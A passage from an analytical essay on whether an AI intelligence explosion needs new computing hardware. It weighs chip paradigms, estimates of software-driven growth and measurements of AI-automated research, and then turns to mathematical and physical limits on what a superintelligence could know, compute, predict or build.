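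The fourth premise, about lost time, is better supported. Bennett showed 53 years ago that computers need not erase bits, and the best complete test chip saves 29% of the energy used by an adder. At recent rates of improvement, silicon would reach Ho and colleagues' central estimate of its ceiling around 2038. To take over without a delay, reversible chips would therefore have to become competitive within about twelve years. Extreme ultraviolet light took more than thirty years to go from first experiments to mass production. AI might speed up the design work, but somebody would still have to build and test the chips.

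| Candidate | Limit relaxed | Limit remaining | Stage reached by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible silicon | Landauer limit; energy lost in switching | Leakage; slower operation; more transistors | Test chip, 29% saving measured on an adder |
| Analogue chips | Moving weights from memory | Noise; converting signals to numbers | Prototype memory blocks |
| Brain-inspired digital chips | Distance between memory and arithmetic | Small memory on each chip; Landauer limit | Working research chips, 25-fold gain on one image task |
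| Photonic interconnects | Energy and delay of copper links | Conversion between light and electricity | Companies developing products |
| Photonic processors | Resistance in the arithmetic | Large components; electronic memory; conversion | Working prototype, less efficient than an H100 |
| Superconducting logic | Resistance; most of the switching energy | Cooling; large switches; scarce memory | Small processor; near-limit memory bit, by estimate |
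| Thermodynamic hardware | Arithmetic needed to produce random samples | Suits few present AI models | Simulations behind the 10,000-fold projection |

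## Whether a singularity needs new hardware at all

If silicon's successor arrives late, it would delay a singularity only if AI systems could not improve far enough on silicon. Better software raises effective compute without adding chips. This casts doubt on the first premise, that a singularity needs vastly more compute, and on the third, that only a new computing paradigm could supply that compute.

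### Forethought's estimate of the room for growth

In March 2025 Forethought estimated how far software, chip design and chip production could each raise effective compute before meeting a limit.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 | How efficiently a brain learns, and how much better it could |
| Better chips of the present kind | 2 | Estimated ceiling for silicon |
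| Better chips that still erase bits | 6 in all | Landauer limit |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | 5 | AI's share of electricity; solar power |
| More chips, with all the Sun's energy | 14 in all | The Sun's total output |

The software figure starts from Forethought's estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP. Forethought assumed that GPT-6 would be as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 was of GPT-2, which put its training run at 10²⁹ FLOP. That is 100,000 times the human figure, so if each of those operations were as useful as one in a brain, software as good as the brain's would gain five orders of magnitude. Software could also do better than the brain, because people spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, often with poor material, and evolution had to build their brains out of living cells. Davidson and Houlden, whose estimate Forethought borrowed,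 put these further gains at 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models, but a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP would be 200 times larger than Grok 4's, the largest that Epoch AI knows of. Measured from Grok 4's run, the gap to the brain is less than three orders of magnitude, and the midpoint falls from twelve orders of magnitude to about ten. The second step is more uncertain, because seven of the twelve orders of magnitude come from a judgement about how much better than a brain anything could learn, and no experiment has tested that judgement.

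The two figures for chips come from the 207-fold ceiling on silicon and from the Landauer limit. For production, Forethought estimated that data centres used 1–1.5% of the world's electricity and that AI accounted for 10–20% of that, so AI used 0.1–0.3% of the total. The Earth-based figure is the 300,000-fold increase in AI's electricity supply, measured from that share. This figure treats energy as the only constraint, although regulation or diminishing returns could stop growth much earlier. Forethought calls the piece a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

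Together, the figures allow 12 orders of magnitude from software alone, 18 with better chips, and 23 with more chips on Earth, or 32 with all the Sun's energy. Of the 23, 19 would come from better software, better conventional chips and many more of them, and only four require anything beyond present silicon. If Forethought is even roughly right, the word "only" in the third premise is wrong.

Whether the first premise holds depends on the kind of singularity. Kurzweil forecasts 10²⁴ times human intelligence by the end of this century. That would slightly exceed the Earth-based total even if today's AI already equalled humanity, but an intelligence explosion could stop far short of that.

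These totals don't specify how long the improvements would take. At Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold improvement in software each year, twelve orders of magnitude would take twelve years. At the low end of its range, a twofold improvement a year, they would take forty. An explosion would therefore require AI systems to improve software much faster than people do.

### A software-only explosion

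In the equation that Ord takes from Jones, growth on a fixed stock of chips accelerates if λ, the return to adding researchers, exceeds β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Both are hard to measure separately, but it is easier to measure their ratio, λ/β, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Researchers often call this ratio r, but it is called the "return on research" here to distinguish it from the exponent r in the growth equation, which here equals 1 + λ − β. Both have a threshold of 1, above which growth accelerates.

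Suppose that AI does all the research, that λ is 1 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. With a return of 2, the extra researchers more than make up for ideas becoming scarcer, so each doubling takes about 30% less time than the last. In the smooth model, all forty doublings in Forethought's twelve orders of magnitude would take less than two years. With a return of ½, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and the first five take more than fifteen years.

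In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared the recent pace of software progress with the growth in research effort behind it to estimate which side of the threshold AI research is on. They used the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. They concluded that software progress is likely growing faster than effort, which would put the return above 1.

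In a hypothetical case where the number of AI researchers doubled every year, a tenfold yearly improvement in efficiency (3.3 doublings) would give a return of 3.3. With the same growth in researchers, Epoch AI's range for the yearly improvement, from twofold to fiftyfold, would give returns from 1 to 5.6. Nearly all of that range would be high enough for explosive growth.

In this model, the amount of work AI can do explodes. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or a "labour explosion", because A measures how efficiently AI does research at a human level, not how intelligent it is. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, but notes that nobody has yet modelled this.

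### Experiments need chips

The estimate above attributes all the progress to researchers, but the compute that laboratories had for experiments also grew greatly over the same period. A software-only explosion would have to proceed without further growth in compute.

Suppose that researchers and compute contribute equally, and that compute for experiments grew fivefold a year, as compute for frontier training runs did. The combined input then doubled 1.66 times a year, so efficiency doubled twice for each doubling of input. If AI systems now double the number of researchers but the chips stay the same, the combined input rises by only half a doubling. The return on extra researchers falls from 3.3 to 1.0, exactly the threshold. Whether growth explodes in the model therefore depends on how much past progress is credited to chips.

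It also matters whether extra researchers can make up for missing chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the two inputs have equal weight, with L standing for researchers and C for compute, a standard formula for research output is

[½L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½C^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If both start at 1 and the number of researchers then grows a million-fold, research output rises about 250,000-fold when σ is 2. When σ is ½, output never doubles, because the researchers spend nearly all their time waiting for chips. The equal-contribution example above is the borderline case, where σ is 1.

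*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives two conditions for an explosion, that compute and labour substitute easily for each other and that AI improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. It estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution, from data and finds that compute and labour substitute easily in the baseline model but not in a model built around experiments at the frontier.

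Much therefore depends on how large an experiment has to be. An algorithm that trains an equally good model with a tenth of the compute also lets a laboratory run ten such experiments instead of one, so better software partly relieves the shortage of chips. But if an idea's benefit appears only in the largest models, one experiment takes up most of the laboratory's chips, however clever the researchers are. *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* names dependence on compute and the difficulty of finding new algorithms as the possible obstacles to the loop, and experiments are needed to find out whether either would block it.

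### Training takes time

If a laboratory needs three months to train each successor, and each is twice as efficient as the last, forty doublings of efficiency take ten years, only slightly less than the twelve they would take at the present pace. If each successor is ten times as efficient as the last, the same gain takes three years.

Ord's example of an intelligence explosion, a tenfold speed-up, is much more demanding. Software that now improves tenfold a year would have to improve by ten orders of magnitude a year. If each generation took three months, it would have to be more than 300 times as efficient as the one before. An explosion would therefore be hard to achieve long before Ord's theorem about infinite growth became relevant.

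This objection applies only to improvements that need a full training run. Engineers can also make a finished model run on less compute, improve its scaffolding or train it further on particular tasks, and they can test many ideas on small models within days. A laboratory might complete many of these short cycles between full training runs. But the short cycles have fewer possible improvements to draw on, and nobody has shown that they could supply a factor of 300 every three months.

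### Ideas get harder to find

METR has measured how much AI agents can improve software that people have already optimized heavily. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) reports that contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, through 82 recorded improvements. Two of the most active contributors told METR that each further 1% improvement took roughly 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, that work costs about $2,500.

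METR then let six AI models start from the record of March 2026 and spend up to $10,000 each on computing and running costs. People would have improved the record by about 4% with that money. The best two models, Opus-4.8 and GPT-5.5, improved it by about 1.5% and 1%, and the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the AI-generated ideas usable but many of them unoriginal.

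This was a hard test because many people had already searched for improvements to the problem, so it resembles a late stage of self-improvement more than an early one. If AI systems took over research while many easy improvements remained, they would at first do much better. Newer models have also come out since the test.

### Naam's estimate of the loop

The futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam made the most quantitative recent case against an intelligence explosion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to do research autonomously at some point, but does not expect runaway improvement without a major conceptual breakthrough.

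The simplest model of a feedback loop shows what such a shortfall would mean. Suppose each improvement in AI leads to further improvements g times its size. One discovery by people then produces a total gain of

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

At g = 1 the sum grows without limit, and the loop can keep going without people. If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak for that, g is between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI adds only 11% to 25% to what people achieve. Automating research would then be useful, but progress would still depend on people's work.

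Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (October 2026) draws part of its evidence from how OpenAI's researchers used AI. By Naam's summary, they used 124 times as many tokens each (the fragments of text that models read and write) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If the number of experiments rises as a power of the number of tokens, the exponent is about 0.1, and doubling the experiments again would take more than a thousand times as many tokens.

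The 1.6 figure may reflect a shortage of compute more than a small contribution from the agents. Experiments run on chips, and agents that write more text do not create more chips. The agents may help researchers choose better experiments, which a count of experiments would miss.

Naam also doubted that benchmarks show how well AI does research. The model Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on METR coding tasks that take people three hours. Naam found that models reached the same success rate on OpenAI's own research tasks only when the tasks were about 15 minutes long. He acknowledged that the two sets of tasks differ, but the twelvefold gap is a good reason not to forecast automated research directly from benchmark results.

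### Adding more agents

Even if a single AI researcher is no better than a person, a laboratory could run millions of them. The models of an explosion make generous assumptions about what those millions would achieve. Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, according to Naam, assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling research labour multiplies the rate of software improvement by 2.6. In Jones's terms, that 2.6-fold increase implies a λ of about 1.4, well above the maximum of 1 that Jones allowed.

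Naam reviewed experiments with teams of agents and found much smaller gains. More agents solved more problems in the same time, but their ability to solve harder problems rose only logarithmically with their number, or even more slowly. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of the number of agents adds the same amount. Going from one agent to a thousand takes about ten doublings and going to a billion takes about thirty, so a billion agents would gain only three times as much as a thousand. Returns that weak could not sustain the loop if each doubling of software efficiency kept requiring a fixed percentage more research.

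The best-known achievement of a large team seems to be evidence against this. About 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, by working at once for 88 hours, or about a century of agent time in total. Naam replies that without a comparison with smaller teams, nobody can tell how much the extra agents contributed, or whether a hundred would have done nearly as well.

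The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws the opposite lesson from the same proof. In a passage quoted in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), he argues that AI research resembles the mathematics that models are now best at, because both reward persistence in collecting easy gains that people have overlooked. The comparison works well for parts of AI research that a computer can score with little compute, such as making code run faster. It is weaker for ideas that need a large training run to test, because checking a proof takes far less compute than training a frontier model.

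The same post, on the economics writer Noah Smith's blog, also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. As with chips, that alone does not rule out acceleration. Smith, who published both of Naam's essays, was agnostic about an explosion and doubted that it matters much in practice, because AI is already improving so quickly without one.

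### How much research AI does now

The laboratories' newest figures show AI doing a fast-growing share of research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that agents working alone completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates by type of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

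Naam replied in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) that the length of tasks OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time had grown much more slowly since June than influential forecasts implied. Both findings can be true. A model whose failure rate falls from three in four to about half has improved greatly, but it still fails too often to work unsupervised on a project made of hundreds of such tasks.

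The work that isn't automated also limits the speed-up, as in Amdahl's law. If people still have to do a quarter of the work at their old pace, research can go at most four times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. Ord's tenfold speed-up requires that people do no more than a tenth of the work. Automation at Anthropic is still far from that level. Its model Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the company's research and development tasks, but, as Naam pointed out, the chart that reported this figure showed no tasks that Claude had completed autonomously.

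OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If these two losses would reduce output equally, and research output depends on a weighted product of the two inputs, then headcount has a weight of about 0.4 and compute about 0.6. Losing the agents would then cut research output by about 19%. Equivalently, the agents raise output by about 23%, which corresponds to a g of about 0.19, at the top of the range that Naam's estimate implies. This is weak evidence, because the respondents like their tools and the survey measures what they believe rather than what they produce. Still, it gives no sign of a loop near the threshold.

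METR studied Anthropic with extensive access to the company and concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If so, AI raised the pace from about 1.2 times the old rate to 2 times, which makes g about 0.4. The loop would then have to be two and a half times as strong to sustain itself, rather than five or ten times.

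The finding calls for caution because it applies to well-specified tasks, where AI is strongest, and relies on Anthropic's own measure of ability. Anthropic also removed much of the evidence from the public version, including the analysis of bottlenecks. *Iron Makes Iron* reports that some sceptics criticised these gaps, and that others attributed Anthropic's progress to spending on compute, which had grown even faster. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up that began in late 2025, but extra compute for experiments or for running agents could still have contributed.

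Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". A doubling of the pace would be a large change in a technology that was already moving fast, but it is well below Ord's tenfold example. It would count as an early stage of an explosion only if the pace kept rising. g is not fixed, and agents that doubled their success rate on research tasks in seven months may well raise it. But the problems they work on will also get harder, and a measurement from one autumn cannot show which effect will be larger.

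### OpenAI's pretraining record

Another way to look for acceleration is to measure the models instead of the research. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the company's record of pretraining loss on its own code. This loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the later model.

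A model's loss can never reach zero, because some of the text is unpredictable. As the loss approaches this unknown floor, smaller improvements correspond to larger gains in ability. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

METR calculated from the record that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But the earlier period was unusually slow. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years before, and that OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning. Ord worried that the curve's shape might be an artefact of measurement. A change in how the models divide text into tokens could also have affected the comparison.

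Even if the acceleration is real, OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. OpenAI also thinks that 2027 could conceivably bring a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent series in mathematics. It concedes that pretraining research relies more on experiments than mathematics does, but notes that people in the field have often missed simple ideas for years. If these advances come while the laboratories' compute grows no faster than before, they will be much better evidence for a software-driven explosion than anything so far.

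### When an algorithmic paradigm levels off

Forethought's twelve orders of magnitude are the gap between current software and the best possible software, which the current approach to AI may never reach. Ord thinks algorithms are one area where progress might hit a limit. Each basic approach to building AI, like each way of building chips, could follow its own S-curve and level off far below what physics allows. A sceptic can therefore drop the claim that an explosion needs new hardware and argue instead that it needs a new algorithmic paradigm.

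Naam points out that even the most powerful models need far more training data than people do, struggle to learn reliably from experience and fail at some tasks that people find easy. Agents can search through variations on existing methods, but he doubts that they will supply the new concepts. *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026) similarly predicts that friction will weaken the self-improvement loop as systems become more complicated, and that adding agents and compute will lead to more repetition and waste. It draws on Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea of a "complexity brake", in which each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

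Recent history only partly supports the sceptic. Pretraining seemed to stall at OpenAI between 2023 and 2025, but during that time reasoning models became the main source of progress, on the same kind of chips. Pretraining then began improving again, so it had not reached its ceiling.

A new algorithm can also spread much faster than a new kind of computer. Reversible chips need new designs, new manufacturing methods and eventually new factories, whereas a laboratory can try a new training method on the chips it already has. But somebody has to think of the method first, which could take a month or thirty years. Nobody can estimate that wait from trends in efficiency, which mostly reflect improvements to known methods.

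A low ceiling would not necessarily prevent an explosion. If present methods allowed only three of Forethought's twelve orders of magnitude, the same chips could still run a thousand times as many AI researchers as before. Ord similarly argues that a faster-than-exponential model of growth will probably fail sooner than an exponential one, but not necessarily at a lower level of ability. To prevent an explosion, the ceiling would have to lie close to the level at which AI takes over most of the research, and there is no reason to expect that from either the laboratories' records or the limits of physics.

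## What a superintelligence could not do even with vastly more compute

If neither chips nor algorithms stop an intelligence explosion near the human level, the remaining limits come from mathematics and from the world outside the computer. These limits determine how far the word "godlike" in the sceptical argument's conclusion can apply. People who use the word seem to mean that a superintelligence could know everything, solve any problem, predict everything and build anything instantly. More compute helps with some of these powers much more than with others.

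### Knowing everything

Some questions have definite answers that no computer can reliably find. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose someone had such a program, H. They could write another program, D, that runs H on D itself, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. The proof does not depend on speed or memory, so a faster computer does not help.

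The Busy Beaver numbers show how quickly such questions become intractable. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine (a very simple model of a computer) with n internal states can take before stopping, among those that do stop when started on a blank tape. Mathematicians proved in 2024 that BB(5) is 47,176,870. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* that BB(10) exceeds Graham's number, which has far too many digits to write out in the observable universe. He also reported that the value of BB(230) cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics.

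Mathematicians usually prove a result of this kind by designing a machine that searches for a contradiction in the axioms and stops only if it finds one. If the axioms settled the value of BB for machines of that size, a mathematician could run the machine for that number of steps. If it had not stopped by then, it never would, and this would prove from the axioms that they contain no contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so the axioms cannot settle the value if they are consistent. A superintelligence could adopt stronger axioms, perhaps strong enough to settle BB(230), but the same argument would then apply to some larger machine.

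Hardly anyone needs to know BB(230), but many people would pay for a tool that finds every fault in every program, and Turing's theorem rules that out too. The theorem applies only to methods that must work on all programs, so engineers can still write a particular program in a form that a computer can check.

A superintelligence could not recover other facts because the evidence is missing. If someone encrypts a ten-letter message by shifting each letter by a random amount, uses that key once and destroys it, every possible ten-letter message fits the encrypted text equally well, so no amount of compute can pick out the right one. A computer also cannot reconstruct an unrecorded conversation from 1890. Physical laws may preserve the information in principle, but some of it left the Earth as heat radiation, which is now more than 130 light years away and which nothing can catch up with.

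### Solving any problem

A problem can be solvable in principle and still require too much computation, as with the blind search through on-off switches. If each added element doubles the work, a machine a trillion (about 2⁴⁰) times faster can handle 140 elements instead of 100 in the same time. The table shows how strongly this gain depends on how the work grows with the number of elements.

| Work for n elements | Size handled now | Size handled a trillion times faster |
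|---|---|---|
| n | 100 | 100 trillion |
| n² | 100 | 100 million |
| n³ | 100 | 1 million |
| 2ⁿ | 100 | 140 |
| n! (trying every order) | 100 | 105 |

Computer scientists draw the main line between the third row and the fourth. The class P contains yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The class NP contains yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. One example is deciding whether a round trip through a list of cities can be made within a given distance. Anyone can add up the length of a proposed route, but finding a short enough one may take an enormous search. This problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Nobody has proved that no such method exists, so whether P equals NP is still an open question.

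Physical processes don't appear to offer a shortcut for solving NP-complete problems. Aaronson's survey *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005) examined proposals ranging from soap films to time travel. Soap films between pegs tend to shrink towards the shortest connecting network, so Aaronson tested them by dipping pegged glass plates into soapy water. The films did not always form the shortest network, especially with more pegs. Another proposal is to leave a computer running on Earth, fly off at nearly the speed of light, and return after a billion years have passed at home. But the energy needed for the journey grows in proportion to the years gained. Aaronson suggested that physicists might treat the difficulty of NP-complete problems as a principle like the second law of thermodynamics. Quantum computers are not a known exception, since their proven speedup on a blind search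 is only quadratic.

A limit that rests on an unproved assumption may turn out not to be a limit. The 1999 Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about setting on-off switches to satisfy a list of conditions. It held that the work must grow exponentially with the number of switches. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it with algorithms that AI models had found. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that computer scientist Daniel Lokshtanov thought about 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look.

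The practical effect is tiny. Aaronson gives the new running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). The best earlier methods needed about 1.31ⁿ steps. Assuming natural logarithms and no hidden constants, the new method is faster only above about 900,000 switches. At that size, the number of steps either method needs has more than 100,000 digits.

### What the proofs that VP ≠ VNP imply

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of a limit that does not rest on an assumption. The proofs concern the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of many products, 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them for a 20-by-20 table. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes about n³ steps for an n-by-n table. The computer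 scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

VP is, roughly, the class of algebraic expressions that a computer can build with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent. The proofs established that the two differ. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Anthropic's version shows that the permanent needs at least about

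2^((log n)^(4/3)) = n^((log n)^(1/3))

steps, apart from a constant in the exponent. Because the exponent on the right keeps rising, this eventually exceeds n³, n¹⁰ and every other fixed power. No future algorithm can avoid this if it uses only additions and multiplications, whoever or whatever designs it.

But the bound is much weaker than exponential. With the constant set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, it is about 3 million steps for a 1,000-by-1,000 table, and it exceeds n³ only when n is above 134 million. The best known exact method would take more than 10³⁰⁰ steps for the same 1,000-by-1,000 table. The bound also applies only to exact answers. In 2001, Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found an efficient way to approximate the permanent of any table with no negative numbers.

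VP ≠ VNP does not imply that P ≠ NP. A program that checks whether a short route exists doesn't need to calculate an expression that encodes every route. Arithmetic circuits may also be much weaker than ordinary programs, as *Computational Complexity* illustrates. To test whether an arithmetic circuit always outputs zero, one can enter random numbers and check for a nonzero result. The corresponding question about circuits of ANDs and ORs is NP-complete even for very shallow circuits. Fortnow does not expect to live to see a proof that P ≠ NP, whether by a human or a machine. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, Aaronson felt for the first time that such a proof might not be far away.

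In the same week, OpenAI proved a result that bears more directly on AI. Multiplying two n-by-n tables takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions in an arithmetic circuit. For tables of 1,000 by 1,000, that is about 2.8 million, compared with a billion by the schoolbook method. Better algorithms can therefore reduce the number of multiplications at this size by a factor of about 350 at most. This limits one kind of software improvement, although developers could get around it by designing AI systems that multiply fewer or smaller tables.

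### Naam's argument from complexity

Naam used this kind of mathematics to argue against the singularity long before he estimated the strength of the self-improvement loop in 2026. His essay *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* used the example of computational chemistry, which is still hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than in the 1950s. If designing minds is similar, raising intelligence gets harder faster than intelligence grows. Assuming that designing a mind of intelligence N takes work proportional to N², Naam concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself.

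The 70% seems to come from setting N² equal to 2, which gives an N of 1.41. But by that formula the human team, with an intelligence of 1, could only have built an AI equal to itself. If the team built an AI of intelligence 2, the team did 4 units of work, and an AI twice as capable should do 8 in the same time. Its successors would then have intelligences of 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, approaching a ceiling of 4. Naam published charts with this shape in a follow-up essay, where nearly every assumption of nonlinear difficulty made progress level off.

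The ceiling comes from making each generation start again from nothing. If researchers keep what their predecessors learned, the AI has to do only the additional work. With total work proportional to I² and a work rate proportional to I,

d(I²)/dt = kI, so dI/dt = k/2

and intelligence rises steadily without a ceiling. Naam was right that this is no runaway, even so. In terms of the growth equation, it is the case r = 0.

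The model also keeps the hardware fixed. Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* objects to this, noting that an AI could produce an equally intelligent successor by copying itself. It treats the difficulty of each further doubling as a reason to acquire more computers. Under Naam's N² rule, with every generation starting afresh, intelligence could double with each generation if the amount of hardware doubled too. The dispute then returns to how fast anyone can build chips and power stations, where the sceptic has a better case.

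Most of Branwen's essay disputes the inference that machines must be weak because some problems are hard. Complexity theorists usually prove results about worst cases and exact answers, and people rarely need either. In 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts that within three months researchers knew that no route could be more than 69 units shorter than his, which was 855,597 units long. Proving that his was the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of 85 years on one computer. A delivery company would have been satisfied with the route without that proof. Protein folding, one of Naam's own examples, is similar. Finding the best fold can be exponentially hard in the worst case, but Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the shapes of many natural proteins well enough to be useful.

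People can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that navigates badly does much better once someone puts barcodes on the floor.

Small advantages can have large effects, too. By the ratings Branwen quotes, a leading chess program of 2016 would score about 94% in single games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and win about 99.8% of five-game matches, even though chess is intractable for both players. Humans have a larger advantage over cats, with 113 times as many neurons. Each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, yet humans can do vastly more to the planet than cats can.

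Even an approximate solution can be hard to find, as AI recently helped to prove. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns systems of simple equations in which some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations. Finding a choice that satisfies even 1% is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. The release also covered Max Cut, the problem of dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A fast method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum number of links, and no fast method can guarantee more unless P equals NP. A method can still do much better than its guarantee on the networks that people actually have.

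Branwen's reply is weakest on cryptography. Designers of codes choose problems whose typical cases are hard, and an approximately correct key is useless. A superintelligence might therefore be unable to read a well-encrypted message, though it could look for a mistake in the software or persuade someone to hand over the key. No one has proved that today's codes are that good. According to Freedom Bunker's *HOLY SH*T* (2026), Aaronson was "virtually certain" in November that AI laboratories had unpublished breakthroughs in the area, but he had not seen them.

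### Predicting everything

In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting points lead to very different outcomes. A small error grows exponentially at first:

error after time t = e₀ × 2^(t/d)

where e₀ is the initial error and d is the time it takes to double. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements are accurate to 0.1 degrees, and the forecast is useless once it is wrong by 3.2 degrees. That is five doublings, or ten days. Measurements a thousand times finer add ten more doublings, or twenty days. A forecast for a day one year ahead would need thermometers accurate to about 4 × 10⁻⁵⁵ degrees. The random motion of molecules alone makes the temperature of a litre of air fluctuate by about a billionth of a degree, so no such measurement is possible.

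More compute would not help, since even a perfect model of the atmosphere has to start from measurements.

The real atmosphere is harder to predict than this example. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as gusts, grow much faster than errors in large ones. In the standard theory of turbulence, each time forecasters halve the size of the smallest feature they measure, they extend the forecast by only about 63% as much as the previous halving did. If the next halving added a day, all the later ones together would add less than two more. Meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at around two weeks.

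The Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI's agents solved, concerns the equations that govern the weather. Quanta Magazine describes the question as whether some infinitesimally small part of a fluid can begin to flow infinitely fast. The answer was yes, so the equations can produce a literal singularity, though real air cannot because it consists of molecules. This is a great result, but it does not help forecast next month's weather.

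Chaos makes some systems unpredictable much sooner than others. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, but Jacques Laskar calculated in 1989 that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position would make it impossible to predict where the Earth will be in its orbit after about 100 million years. Some averages also remain predictable in chaotic systems. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but the month will almost certainly be warmer there than January.

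People are also hard to predict because someone who learns a machine's prediction can do the opposite, an obstacle that resembles Turing's proof. A machine could keep its predictions secret, but acting on them may reveal them, as when large purchases move a share price. Ord says that even an optimal reasoner may be unable to predict chaotic systems or systems of agents, and that it could still lose an unbalanced game. It also could not beat a child who plays noughts and crosses correctly, since correct play guarantees at least a draw.

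A superintelligence might not need to predict everything if it could intervene. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of a lecture von Neumann gave around 1950: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." This works for balancing a stick on a fingertip, where small, frequent corrections are more effective than any long forecast. Controlling the weather would require measuring and nudging the air repeatedly, faster than the errors grew. Von Neumann had high hopes for weather control, but more than seventy years later nobody can do it on a large scale. No theorem rules it out, but it would take a vast amount of equipment as well as intelligence.

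### Building anything at once

New knowledge about the world usually requires new observations. If two theories fit all the existing data equally well, further thought cannot show which is right, although it may suggest an experiment that would.

Suppose a million hypotheses remain, exactly one is true, and every experiment has a yes-or-no result. Twenty results can distinguish at most 2²⁰ hypotheses, or about a million, so no researcher can be certain of finding the answer with fewer than 20 experiments. A researcher who tested one hypothesis at a time would need about half a million on average. A superintelligence could therefore use 25,000 times fewer experiments, but it would still have to run some. If each took a month, the 20 experiments would take 20 months if each depended on the previous result, or one month if they could all run at the same time.

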